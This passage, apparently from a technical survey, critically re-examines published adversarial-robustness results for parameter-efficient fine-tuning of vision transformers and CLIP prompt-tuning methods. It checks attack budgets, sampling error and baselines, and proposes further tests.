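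(R_module − R_head) / (R_full − R_head) = (32 − 30) / (40 − 30) = 20%

where R is robust accuracy under the same attack procedure.

Training extra values beyond a linear head can make a real model less robust. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) compared six adversarial fine-tuning techniques on robustly pretrained backbones. It reports that on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, training only a linear head gave the most robust model by a substantial margin, with similar clean accuracy. Low-rank updates were useful elsewhere, since LoRA had the highest average robust accuracy across datasets on a vision transformer, at 50.72%.

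Pretraining still matters even when fine-tuning changes every weight. Xu and colleagues started from networks pretrained with different attack budgets, fine-tuned all the weights adversarially, and tested the networks with PGD-10 at 8/255. The table gives results for their standard fine-tuning method and AutoLoRa. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, and their texture dataset has 2,760.

| Pretraining ε | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa | Textures, standard | Textures, AutoLoRa |
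|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 13.33% | 27.21% | 7.23% | 9.63% |
| 4/255 | 30.08% | 32.71% | 23.49% | 27.34% |
| 8/255 | 31.44% | 33.31% | 25.48% | 27.63% |

On the textures, robust pretraining added about 18 points with either method, much more than choosing one method over the other. In a comparison between a module on a robust backbone and full fine-tuning from an ordinary one, the effect of pretraining would therefore look like an effect of the module.

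A comparison that uses the same data and the same attack can still be unfair, because different types of update need different learning rates. When LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, A receives no gradient on the first step, and the product BA grows slowly at first. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for full fine-tuning and 5 for LoRA.

### How much of full fine-tuning survives

FullLoRA places LNLoRA modules in the patch embedding, the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the classification head. The other method in the comparison below is sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), which Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, propose as an alternative to low-rank updates. SAFT adds no module. It runs one epoch of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest average gradients, then goes back to adversarial training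 with only those weights free to change:

θ ← θ − η·( m ⊙ ∇L_adv )

Here η is the learning rate, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the mask m is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest. The result is an ordinary network, so it needs no merging. An evaluator can confirm that it loaded correctly by counting the weights that differ from the backbone's.

Both papers used backbones with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, then trained and tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column shows each AutoAttack result divided by the result for full fine-tuning in the same experiment.

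| Experiment | Backbone | Update | Trained parameters | Clean | PGD-20, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Share of full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullLoRA | ViT-B | Full | 85.15M | 82.83% | 52.85% | 48.26% | 100% |
| FullLoRA | ViT-B | LoRA | 4.72M | 84.11% | 49.96% | 45.13% | 94% |
| FullLoRA | ViT-B | FullLoRA | 4.85M | 87.16% | 51.50% | 46.97% | 97% |
| FullLoRA | ViT-S | Full | 47.34M | 79.94% | 50.84% | 46.22% | 100% |
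| FullLoRA | ViT-S | LoRA | 3.15M | 78.31% | 46.10% | 41.37% | 90% |
| FullLoRA | ViT-S | FullLoRA | 3.25M | 78.97% | 48.57% | 44.95% | 97% |
| FullLoRA | Swin-B | Full | 86.69M | 81.29% | 50.99% | 46.57% | 100% |
| FullLoRA | Swin-B | LoRA | 6.16M | 80.94% | 46.50% | 43.08% | 93% |
| FullLoRA | Swin-B | FullLoRA | 6.29M | 83.66% | 48.23% | 44.21% | 95% |
| SAFT | ViT-B | Full | 85.2M | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% | 100% |
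| SAFT | ViT-B | LoRA | 4.7M | 79.51% | 41.58% | 38.63% | 94% |
| SAFT | ViT-B | SAFT | 3.1M | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% | 101% |
| SAFT | ViT-S | Full | 21.4M | 83.09% | 42.60% | 40.53% | 100% |
| SAFT | ViT-S | LoRA | 1.1M | 75.57% | 38.50% | 34.97% | 86% |
| SAFT | ViT-S | SAFT | 0.8M | 78.13% | 41.49% | 38.47% | 95% |
| SAFT | Swin-B | Full | 85.9M | 72.00% | 39.03% | 35.92% | 100% |
| SAFT | Swin-B | LoRA | 5.9M | 67.29% | 33.38% | 29.85% | 83% |
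| SAFT | Swin-B | SAFT | 4.1M | 67.37% | 37.05% | 33.20% | 92% |

Plain LoRA keeps between 83% and 94% of the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning, FullLoRA between 95% and 97%, and SAFT between 92% and 101%. Token prompts trained with ADAPT kept much less, 57%, in the CIFAR-10 test by Eskandar and colleagues. The two ViT-S backbones are evidently different networks, since one has more than twice as many weights as the other.

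The shares are slightly inflated, because a classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label already has 10% robust accuracy. Subtracting these 10 points from both figures lowers LoRA's share on Swin-B from 83% to 77%.

Both papers include a useful bare-backbone control. Ordinarily trained versions of the same networks scored 0.00% under AutoAttack. Neither paper reports results for the adversarially trained head alone or for the module trained on clean images, but this matters less than it would if the backbones were robust. Yuan and colleagues also adversarially trained only the layer-normalisation scales and offsets in ViT-B, about 40,000 values, and got 20.97% under AutoAttack. FullLoRA's 46.97% is 26 points higher, so most of its robustness requires changes to the large weight matrices.

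FullLoRA's advantage over LoRA comes more from where it puts the updates than from layer normalisation. In the ablation on ViT-B, ordinary LoRA in the attention and feed-forward blocks gave 45.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding LoRA to the patch embedding and head raised this to 46.26%, and adding layer normalisation raised it to 46.94%. Someone who wants to merge the updates into the model's weights can therefore use LoRA in all four places without layer normalisation and lose only 0.68 points.

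Wang and colleagues also tested LNLoRA and found almost no advantage over LoRA. Under AutoAttack, LNLoRA scored 0.44 points higher on ViT-B and 0.39 higher on ViT-S, but 0.01 lower on Swin-B. They state one initial learning rate, 0.04, for all their models. If they used it for the low-rank updates, it was less than a hundredth of the rate Yuan and colleagues chose, and both kinds of LoRA may have been undertrained.

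The results on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, also suggest that training settings affect the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracies for ViT-B of 4.89% with LoRA, 14.34% with SAFT and 14.92% with full fine-tuning. They conclude that low-rank updates become increasingly inadequate on tasks further from the pretraining data. On the same dataset and type of backbone, Yuan and colleagues got 18.42% with LoRA and 22.07% with full fine-tuning. Both experiments used a rank of 32, so rank alone can't explain why LoRA reached 33% of full fine-tuning's accuracy in the first and 83% in the second.

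SAFT's lead over full fine-tuning on ViT-B is also fragile. It is 0.45 percentage points, or 45 images if the test used all 10,000, so sampling error could matter. Full fine-tuning is not a strong baseline here, since its 41.16% is seven points below the 48.26% in the FullLoRA experiment. The lead reversed when Wang and colleagues trained with MART instead, with full fine-tuning reaching 44.73% and SAFT 40.50%. They describe the remaining gap on ViT-S and Swin-B as about one percentage point across attacks, but in their AutoAttack results it is 2.06 points on ViT-S and 2.72 on Swin-B.

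They do provide a good control for the choice of weights. They trained the same number of weights chosen in four ways and tested ViT-B with PGD-20:

| Weights chosen by | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Size in the pretrained network | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Gradient on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
| Gradient on attacked images (SAFT) | 82.55% | 44.41% |

The choice of weights clearly matters, but this too may partly be a learning-rate effect. SAFT chooses the weights with the largest gradients on the kind of images used in training, and with a shared learning rate, those weights move further. The low clean accuracies of the other three networks suggest that they had not learned CIFAR-10 well, let alone how to resist attacks. Tuning the learning rate separately for each selection would show whether it accounts for part of the difference.

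Wang and colleagues also argue that robustness is concentrated in a small set of weights. In a fully trained ViT-B, they set the 5% of weights with the largest accumulated adversarial gradients to zero, and PGD-20 accuracy fell from 43.60% to 3.70%. However, clean accuracy also fell, from 85.04% to 29.82%, so the network lost most of its general ability to classify images. Resetting those weights to their pretrained values would better test what adversarial training added to them.

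### Attacks beyond AutoAttack

Wang and colleagues report results for SAFT against PGD, CW and AutoAttack, but not against an attack designed for the method. Yuan and colleagues also test FullLoRA against BPDA and ZOO. ViT-B with FullLoRA kept 47.65% accuracy under BPDA and 59.46% under ZOO, compared with 46.97% under AutoAttack. ZOO estimates gradients by making small changes to the image. It cut the undefended ViT-B to 1.32% accuracy, so the fact that it was weaker than AutoAttack against FullLoRA is reasonable evidence that the model's gradients are usable. The BPDA result is harder to interpret, because BPDA approximates non-differentiable parts of a defense. FullLoRA has none, and the paper doesn't state what the attack approximated.

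The lack of an adaptive attack matters less here than for a prompt chosen at test time, because these classifiers are deterministic and differentiable. The main remaining doubt is about saturated attention in vision transformers, and an evaluator can run Jain and Dutta's rescaling attack unmodified on a merged LoRA network or a SAFT model. A second attack that also takes little compute would transfer adversarial images from the fully fine-tuned model, which starts from the same weights and may share many weaknesses with the partly trained one.

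Some results for FullLoRA's baselines are also odd. With Aurora, another parameter-efficient method, ViT-B kept 39.87% accuracy under AutoAttack but 38.50% under CW and 37.21% under BPDA. In the CIFAR-10 rows for full fine-tuning, LoRA and FullLoRA, AutoAttack is always the strongest attack.

### Elytra's stored attacks

LoRA's ease of merging helps only if the evaluator attacks the merged network. Blasingame, Neddo and Liu (2025), in *LoRA as a Flexible Framework for Securing Large Vision Systems*, propose LoRA updates as security patches for traffic sign classifiers. A later version of the paper calls the patches Elytra. When someone discovers a new attack, the owner trains a small update on images from that attack and distributes it.

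Their training objective is the usual min-max problem, with the patch included in the inner maximisation. They train on stored adversarial images instead of solving the inner problem during training, arguing that the adversary has already solved it. In support they cite Danskin's theorem, which lets a trainer compute the gradient of the worst-case loss at the worst-case image. But the theorem requires the worst image for the current weights, and the stored images may no longer be the worst ones once the patch changes.

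Blasingame and colleagues appear not to have recomputed their attacks against the patched classifier. Their formulas for FGSM and PGD use the weights without the patch, and they describe testing as comparing accuracy on adversarial samples before and after patching. In the first version, all six patches trained on PGD images also made the classifier more accurate on PGD images than on clean ones at every budget tested, which would not happen consistently if the attack raised the patched classifier's own loss. One patched Swin-B, for example, scored 99.57% on clean signs and 99.95% on signs attacked with ε = 0.15 (about 38/255).

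Such gains are possible when the attacker computes the perturbation without the patch. The perturbation depends on the true label, because the attack pushes the original network's prediction away from that label. A patch trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called a similar effect "label leaking". An attacker who used the patched network's gradient would have no reason to produce perturbations that reveal the label to the patch.

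The later version tests 8/255 AutoAttack images on two backbones:

| Patch trained on | ViT, clean | ViT, AutoAttack images | Swin-B, clean | Swin-B, AutoAttack images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 97.74% | 73.65% | 97.68% | 83.37% |
| AutoAttack images | 98.99% | 97.92% | 98.96% | 98.98% |
| Signs with square stickers | 98.98% | 75.38% | 99.49% | 92.05% |

The accuracies in the first row are suspiciously high. At the same stated budget, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.00% on the undefended transformers in the FullLoRA and SAFT experiments. Traffic signs may be harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images, but 73.65% or 83.37% accuracy for an ordinary transformer under attack suggests a fault in the attack or in how the attacked images were passed to the classifier.

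A patch trained on clean images would have been a useful control, as the last row shows. The sticker patch was trained without any AutoAttack images, but it still gave Swin-B more than half of the improvement that the AutoAttack patch did. Clean accuracy also rose, so some of the benefit may come from extra training on traffic signs. Some may also come from changing the weights, because the attack images were made for the original ones.

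Combining patches creates another network to test. When Blasingame and colleagues merged five separately trained patches, clean accuracy fell to 59.30% on ViT and 45.70% on Swin-B. Training each patch on top of the last avoided this drop and gave at least 98.24% accuracy on the AutoAttack images. But those images were again made to attack the unpatched network.

Elytra's figures therefore apply only to stored attacks on the original classifier. Other methods trained on attacks computed without the added module did badly once the attacker took the module into account. To test whether Elytra does better, an evaluator can confirm that AutoAttack breaks the unpatched network, then merge the patch and run the same code on the result.

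## Checking budgets, samples and tables in a published claim

Even when every attack targets the right classifier, the size of a published gain depends on the perturbation budget, the test images, the baselines and the averaging method. Readers can check much of this from the paper alone.

### One method at two budgets

*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) proposed CAPT, which learns prompts for the first nine layers of both CLIP encoders. Its image encoder comes from TeCoA, a method that adversarially fine-tunes CLIP's encoder before any prompt is added. The introduction claims that CAPT beats the state of the art on ImageNet by 7.51 points in robust accuracy, averaged over four training-set sizes. Comparing CAPT with the best other method at each size gives exactly that lead at ε = 4/255, but puts CAPT 3.67 points behind at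 ε = 1/255.

| Training images per class | CAPT, 4/255 | Best other, 4/255 | CAPT, 1/255 | Best other, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.26% | 11.21% | 29.87% | 38.66% |
| 4 | 16.69% | 11.52% | 34.24% | 39.79% |
| 16 | 21.73% | 12.90% | 38.93% | 40.83% |
| 100 | 24.48% | 12.49% | 43.07% | 41.53% |
| Average | 19.54% | 12.03% | 36.53% | 40.20% |

The budget may not be the only cause. Hand-written prompts have 39.63% clean accuracy in the first comparison and 55.16% in the second, so the two comparisons evidently used different encoders. But a reader who saw results at only one budget would misjudge how CAPT compares with the alternatives.

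Yang and colleagues took ε = 1/255 from the TeCoA paper and 4/255 from RobustBench, which uses 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. One reason to use a smaller ε for larger images is that the attacker can change more values. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one. If every value changes by the full ε, the total Euclidean change is about 1.5 for a CLIP image at 1/255 and 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. But image size doesn't explain why CLIP papers use 1/255 when RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet images of about the same size.

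Robustness at a budget of 1/255 can disappear at larger budgets. Zhang and colleagues trained NAP-Tuning, their successor to AdvPT, at three budgets and tested each resulting model at four. They don't name the dataset, but the first clean accuracy matches their result for Flowers with ViT-B/16.

| Training ε | Clean | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1% | 86.5% | 67.0% | 17.1% | 0.1% |
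| 2/255 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 75.3% | 38.1% | 1.3% |
| 4/255 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 75.7% | 55.9% | 11.8% |

The model trained at 1/255 has 86.5% robust accuracy at that budget and almost none at 8/255. A paper that reports only the 86.5% figure is accurate, but readers may compare that figure with CIFAR-10 results measured at 8/255.

Rounding also matters more when the budget is small. An 8-bit image file stores pixel values in steps of 1/255, so saving an attacked image can shift each value by up to half a step. That is half of a 1/255 budget but only a sixteenth of an 8/255 budget. An evaluator who saves and reloads the images should check that they still fool the classifier.

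### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If a fraction p of n randomly chosen test images survives the attack, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96·√( p(1 − p)/n )

An accuracy of 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.58 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±3.1 percentage points. A 99% interval uses 2.58 instead of 1.96.

| Test images | 95% interval at 50% accuracy | 99% interval at 50% accuracy |
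|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±9.1 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±5.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.3 points |

The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If the model classifies none of 200 attacked images correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although the true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%.

Comparing two classifiers on the same images usually gives a more precise answer than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose classifier A survives b attacks that B doesn't, and B survives c attacks that A doesn't. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its 95% interval is approximately

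±1.96·√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose A scores 52% and B scores 50% under attack on the same 1,000 images. Let b be the number of images only A classifies correctly, and c the number only B does. If b = 60 and c = 40, A's lead is 2.0 points with a 95% interval of ±2.0. If b = 220 and c = 200, the lead is the same but the interval is ±4.0. Treating the scores as coming from separate samples would give ±4.4 in both cases. To count b and c, the evaluator has to attack each classifier separately, starting from the same clean images, and record which images each one still classifies correctly.

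SAFT's lead of 45 images over full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret without a record of how many images the two networks disagreed on. If the test used 10,000 images and the networks disagreed on 1,500, the lead would be 0.45 ± 0.76 percentage points, which is no evidence of a difference. If they disagreed on only 400, it would be 0.45 ± 0.39 points, which excludes zero.

None of these intervals accounts for variation in training or for a weak attack, which can inflate accuracy by tens of points. Yang and colleagues drew the training images for each few-shot experiment once and used the same ones for every method. That makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how much the results would change with a different draw. With one training image per class, the change could be large, so researchers should repeat the training with several draws.

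### Checkpoints and weak baselines

Robust accuracy can rise and fall during adversarial training. If researchers test every checkpoint on the test images and report the best, they are using the test data to tune the model. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on its own 1,000 images. The best would score about 3 points too high on average. Testing them all on the same images reduces this bias because their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be about 1.5 points.

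Choosing a checkpoint with a weak attack also risks selecting the one with the most gradient masking. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by reporting the last checkpoint. Researchers who want to choose a checkpoint can do so by attacking a held-out part of the training data.

A new method can also look good because its baselines were poorly trained. One of CAPT's baselines is partial adversarial fine-tuning (PAFT), which adversarially trains a linear head on the frozen image encoder. On ImageNet at 4/255, PAFT's clean accuracy fell from 31.92% with 16 training images per class to 17.12% with 100, and its robust accuracy fell from 12.90% to 7.26%. The number of passes through the data also fell, from 50 to 20, but the head still saw 2.5 times as many images in total. More data shouldn't make a well-tuned linear head this much less accurate, so CAPT's large lead over PAFT at 100 images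 per class is poor evidence that CAPT is the better method.

The pixel-prompt baseline in the same paper has a different fault. According to the supplement, its training attacks were computed independently of the prompt. The same fault left the baselines of Eskandar and colleagues with almost no robustness, and it may partly explain why the pixel prompt raised ImageNet robust accuracy only from 10.28% to 11.18%.

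Comparisons also need to account for the training budget. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*, train prompts with a method called ER-APT, which develops a whole population of perturbations for each training image:

1. Take a gradient step on every perturbation.
2. Keep the third of them that give the highest loss.
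3. Add random noise to some survivors and mix pairs of others to make new perturbations.
4. Repeat, then train the prompts only on the survivors of the last round.

With 30 perturbations, each round of ER-APT's evolutionary search needs 30 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for ordinary PGD. ER-APT also adjusts the balance between clean and robust loss during training, while earlier methods used fixed weights. Showing that the search itself helps would require training FAP, which ER-APT is claimed to beat, with the same number of gradient calculations and the same weighting rule. The finished prompts still need testing with AutoAttack, because a strong attack during training doesn't make the final test strong.

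### Checks on the printed tables

Several checks take only a calculator:

- Recompute every average from the individual results.
- Look for accuracy under attack that is higher than clean accuracy. An attacker can always submit the clean image, so this shouldn't happen on the same model and images.
- Look for accuracy under AutoAttack that is higher than under PGD at the same ε.
- Compare results for the same model wherever they appear in the paper.

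CAPT fails the last check. In the main comparisons on Stanford Cars with 16 images per class, it has 74.59% clean and 26.17% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and 77.02% and 51.37% at ε = 1/255. In the experiment that removes parts of the training loss, the full method has 76.07% and 35.65%. These figures don't match the main results at either ε, and Yang and colleagues don't state which ε they used there. Plain adversarial training was slightly more robust than the full method in that experiment, at 36.70%, but its clean accuracy was only 44.35%.

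A side-by-side list of the test conditions makes it easier to see which published results are comparable:

| | CAPT | NAP-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP with a TeCoA image encoder | Ordinary CLIP |
| ε in the main tests | 1/255 and 4/255 | 1/255 |
| Training attack | PGD-3 | PGD-5 |
| Test attacks | PGD-100 with step ε/4 and a random start | PGD-100, AutoAttack and a transfer attack at 8/255 |
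| Test images | Complete test sets | 1,000 for ImageNet, standard test splits elsewhere |
| What the attacker knows | Both encoders and all prompts | Both encoders and the text prompt |

CAPT's PGD test includes the learned prompts and has a sensible step size, but it uses only one kind of attack. The obvious next test is AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget at which CAPT claims its largest gains. NAP-Tuning was tested with AutoAttack, and it claims a much larger lead than CAPT does.

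### NAP-Tuning's claim and its correction

NAP-Tuning keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and puts learned prompts in all twelve layers of each. It also adds small two-layer networks called TokenRefiners, which correct the features of each token z:

z ↦ z + φ(z)

The output φ(z) should cancel the distortion from an attack and be close to zero for a clean image. A TokenRefiner is thus similar to an adapter, and AutoAttack can run through it without modification.

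Zhang and colleagues train the prompts and TokenRefiners together on 16 images per class. The training loss is the clean loss plus a weighted loss under PGD-5. The weight rises from about 0.03 to 5 over 90 passes through the data, so training focuses on clean accuracy first and robustness later.

The 2025 version of the paper reported average accuracy with ViT-B/16 of 51.4% under AutoAttack, 33.5 points above the best baseline, and 50.7% under PGD-100. This was suspicious because accuracy should be higher under PGD. The results for the eleven individual datasets follow the expected order, averaging 48.9% under AutoAttack and 49.9% under PGD. A later version reports these corrected averages and reduces the claimed lead to 32.3 points. The reversal therefore came from an averaging error, not a faulty attack. Zhang and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis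 and Machine Intelligence* in June 2026.

FAP's average accuracy is also much higher in the later version, at 37.8% under PGD-100 and 16.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.3% and 2.2% in 2025. The odd EuroSAT result, where FAP did better under AutoAttack than under PGD, has disappeared. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the fall to 2.2% is no longer a reliable guide to FAP's robustness.

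The corrected averages for ViT-B/16 are below. APD is Adversarial Prompt Distillation, AdvPT-VLI is a version of AdvPT with separate prompts in both encoders, and M-Attack is the transfer attack.

| Method | Clean | M-Attack, 8/255 | PGD-100, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 65.3% | 25.4% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| APD | 67.5% | 38.6% | 40.7% | 13.6% |
| FAP | 68.5% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 16.1% |
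| AdvPT-V | 54.4% | 39.4% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvPT-VLI | 51.1% | 41.9% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| NAP-Tuning | 73.5% | 58.8% | 49.9% | 48.9% |

### Evidence for the claim

The evaluation is stronger than most in this field because the attacker knows the learned text prompt, which AdvPT's original attacker did not, and the tests include AutoAttack. Sampling error is far too small to explain NAP-Tuning's lead. Even on ImageNet, where the test used only 1,000 images, NAP-Tuning is ahead of AdvPT-VLI by 11.3 points, with an interval of ±3.6 if the two results are treated as separate samples.

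The tests at several budgets are good evidence that NAP-Tuning's gradients are usable. At 8/255, the white-box attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, apparently on Flowers, while M-Attack left 76.5% on that dataset. If TokenRefiners severely masked the gradients, the white-box attack should have been less effective at 8/255 too.

The same result helps clarify an ambiguity in the threat model. Zhang and colleagues say that the attacker has both encoders and the text prompt, but they don't mention the image prompts or TokenRefiners. An attack that left these out would probably have failed on many images even at 8/255. So the attack in that test most likely went through the complete classifier, though Zhang and colleagues don't confirm that AutoAttack did.

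The M-Attack results are weaker evidence of robustness. M-Attack was designed to transfer to commercial vision-language models, and at 8/255 it left even plain CLIP with 25.4% accuracy, whereas PGD-100 left it with 6.0% at 1/255. In eight cases across the two CLIP models, all involving baselines that extend AdvPT, accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. For example, AdvPT-VLJ, which links the prompts in the two encoders, had 10.3% accuracy on clean Aircraft images and 19.5% on attacked ones. Either M-Attack was ineffective in these cases or the clean and attacked results came from different models or images.

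### Where the 32-point lead comes from

NAP-Tuning leads APD by only 9.2 points under PGD-100. Its lead is much larger under AutoAttack because switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowers APD's accuracy by 27.1 points and NAP-Tuning's by 1.1. The same switch lowers FAP's accuracy by 21.7 points. On Flowers, FAP falls from 75.3% to 19.4%, while NAP-Tuning falls from 86.6% to 86.2%.

A small drop is plausible for an adversarially trained model at 1/255, because the loss can't curve much within such a small budget. The large drops are harder to explain, and suggest that PGD-100, whose step size Zhang and colleagues don't state, was poorly suited to FAP and APD. Without separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks, readers can't tell whether the attack that broke FAP and APD also worked on NAP-Tuning.

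The average also combines very different results. NAP-Tuning's lead over AdvPT-VLI under AutoAttack ranges from 11.3 points on ImageNet to 70.0 on Flowers. Flowers and Stanford Cars contribute 11.8 points of the 32.3-point average lead, and without them the average is 25.0. NAP-Tuning is ahead on every dataset, so the ranking doesn't depend on the average, but a user with ImageNet-like images should expect a much smaller benefit than the average.

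The change in clean accuracy also varies by dataset. NAP-Tuning's average is 8.2 points above plain CLIP's because of gains of more than 30 points on both EuroSAT and Aircraft. Accuracy falls from 85.8% to 60.6% on Food101 and from 66.7% to 57.6% on ImageNet.

### Baselines that did better elsewhere

Some of the baselines look undertrained, which would make them easy to beat. AdvPT-VLI, the best of them under AutoAttack, averages 51.1% clean accuracy, 14.2 points below plain CLIP, even though it was trained on images from each dataset. On EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, its clean accuracy is 18.2%.

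APD and FAP also did better in earlier tests by Luo and colleagues, averaging 48.38% and 45.25% under PGD-100 at 1/255, compared with 40.7% and 37.8% here. NAP-Tuning's 49.9% is only 1.5 points above the earlier APD result. The earlier figures are probably too high because of the attack's step size, so the small gap doesn't show that the methods are equally robust. But it is a reason to run the same attacks on the models that Luo and colleagues trained.

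The comparison with a fine-tuned encoder is the most doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that NAP-Tuning has much higher clean accuracy than TeCoA on ViT-B/32 and conclude that fine-tuning damages CLIP's general abilities. Yang and colleagues tested TeCoA encoders with the same architecture, datasets, ε and number of PGD steps, and got much better results:

| ViT-B/32, PGD-100 at 1/255 | Average clean | Average robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
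|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | 36.8% | 21.5% | – | – |
| TeCoA with hand-written prompts, Yang and colleagues | 45.2% | 32.1% | 55.16% | 38.49% |
| TeCoA with a trained linear head (PAFT), Yang and colleagues | 66.4% | 51.0% | 52.42% | 39.12% |
| NAP-Tuning | 69.1% | 44.9% | 48.9% | 26.5% |

The linear head, also trained on 16 images per class, had 6.1 points more robust accuracy than NAP-Tuning but 2.7 points less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, even the version with hand-written prompts beat NAP-Tuning on both measures, though the TeCoA encoder may have had much more ImageNet training.

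These results come from separate papers, and PGD-100 may not have been equally strong in both. The TeCoA encoder also requires adversarial fine-tuning, which NAP-Tuning is designed to avoid. But the encoder can be fine-tuned once and reused for every dataset, so the linear head is a serious alternative that NAP-Tuning's evaluation needs to include.

The claimed savings in training time are also exaggerated. The paper calls NAP-Tuning's efficiency "orders of magnitude superior" to full fine-tuning, but it reports training times on the Pets dataset of 99 minutes for NAP-Tuning and 123 minutes for TeCoA, a saving of about 20%.

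### What TokenRefiners contribute

Zhang and colleagues report that training without TokenRefiners collapsed to near-random accuracy on both Flowers and ImageNet. In another experiment on the same datasets, models without TokenRefiners learned normally but were less robust. These results are hard to reconcile unless the training differed.

The cause of any improvement is also uncertain, because TokenRefiners add capacity as well as a new design. The paper describes the number of trained parameters only as "low-medium". If each TokenRefiner in the image encoder has two full-width layers, the twelve of them contain about 14 million weights, a sixth of the encoder. Ordinary adapters of that size, trained the same way, might perform as well.

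The paper also reports that attacks move the features by 1.96 for NAP-Tuning, 3.58 for FAP and 8.67 for plain CLIP. This is consistent with TokenRefiners repairing features, but the distances depend on the attack. An attack that fails for some other reason would also leave the features close to where they started. A better test would search directly for the image within 1/255 of the original that moves NAP-Tuning's features the most.

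Finally, adding DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification, raised accuracy under attack by an average of 12.9 points. Zhang and colleagues don't describe an attack that goes through this random cleaning step. Purification defences have lost most of their apparent robustness under such attacks, so the gain shouldn't count towards NAP-Tuning's robustness.

### Tests that would settle the claim

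Most of the missing tests need only the trained models and a few hundred images per dataset. A sampling error of several points would not matter much when the lead is 32 points.

| Test at 1/255 unless stated | If NAP-Tuning's claim is right | What another result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Run AutoAttack's four parts separately on NAP-Tuning, FAP and APD | The gradient attacks agree closely on NAP-Tuning, and Square is weaker | If Square or FAB breaks many images that both versions of APGD miss, the gradients are misleading |
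| Run PGD with 1,000 steps, ten restarts and a logit-difference loss, in single precision | Accuracy stays near 48.9% | A clear fall means that the published attacks had not converged |
| Ignore φ when computing gradients, and separately transfer images from plain CLIP and FAP | Both attacks do less damage than the end-to-end attack | If either does more, TokenRefiners are hiding adversarial images from the end-to-end attack |
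| Maximise the change in the features after each TokenRefiner, then continue with the classification loss | Few additional images fail | Many new failures mean that the corrections work mainly against the training attack |
| Run AutoAttack at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | Accuracy falls towards zero, as in the existing test | If it levels off, AutoAttack is failing or attacking a different function |
| Train ordinary adapters with the same number of parameters, loss and data | NAP-Tuning remains well ahead | Similar results mean that capacity or training explains the gain, and the method is still useful |
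| Run AutoAttack on a TeCoA encoder with a linear head, using ViT-B/32 | It scores well below NAP-Tuning's 44.0% | A higher score means that a robust encoder with a simple head is the better defence |

The first five tests check whether NAP-Tuning is as robust as reported. The last two could change the explanation or the ranking even if the reported accuracy is correct. The separate AutoAttack runs are the best place to start if time is short, because they would also explain why FAP and APD lose so much more accuracy than NAP-Tuning.
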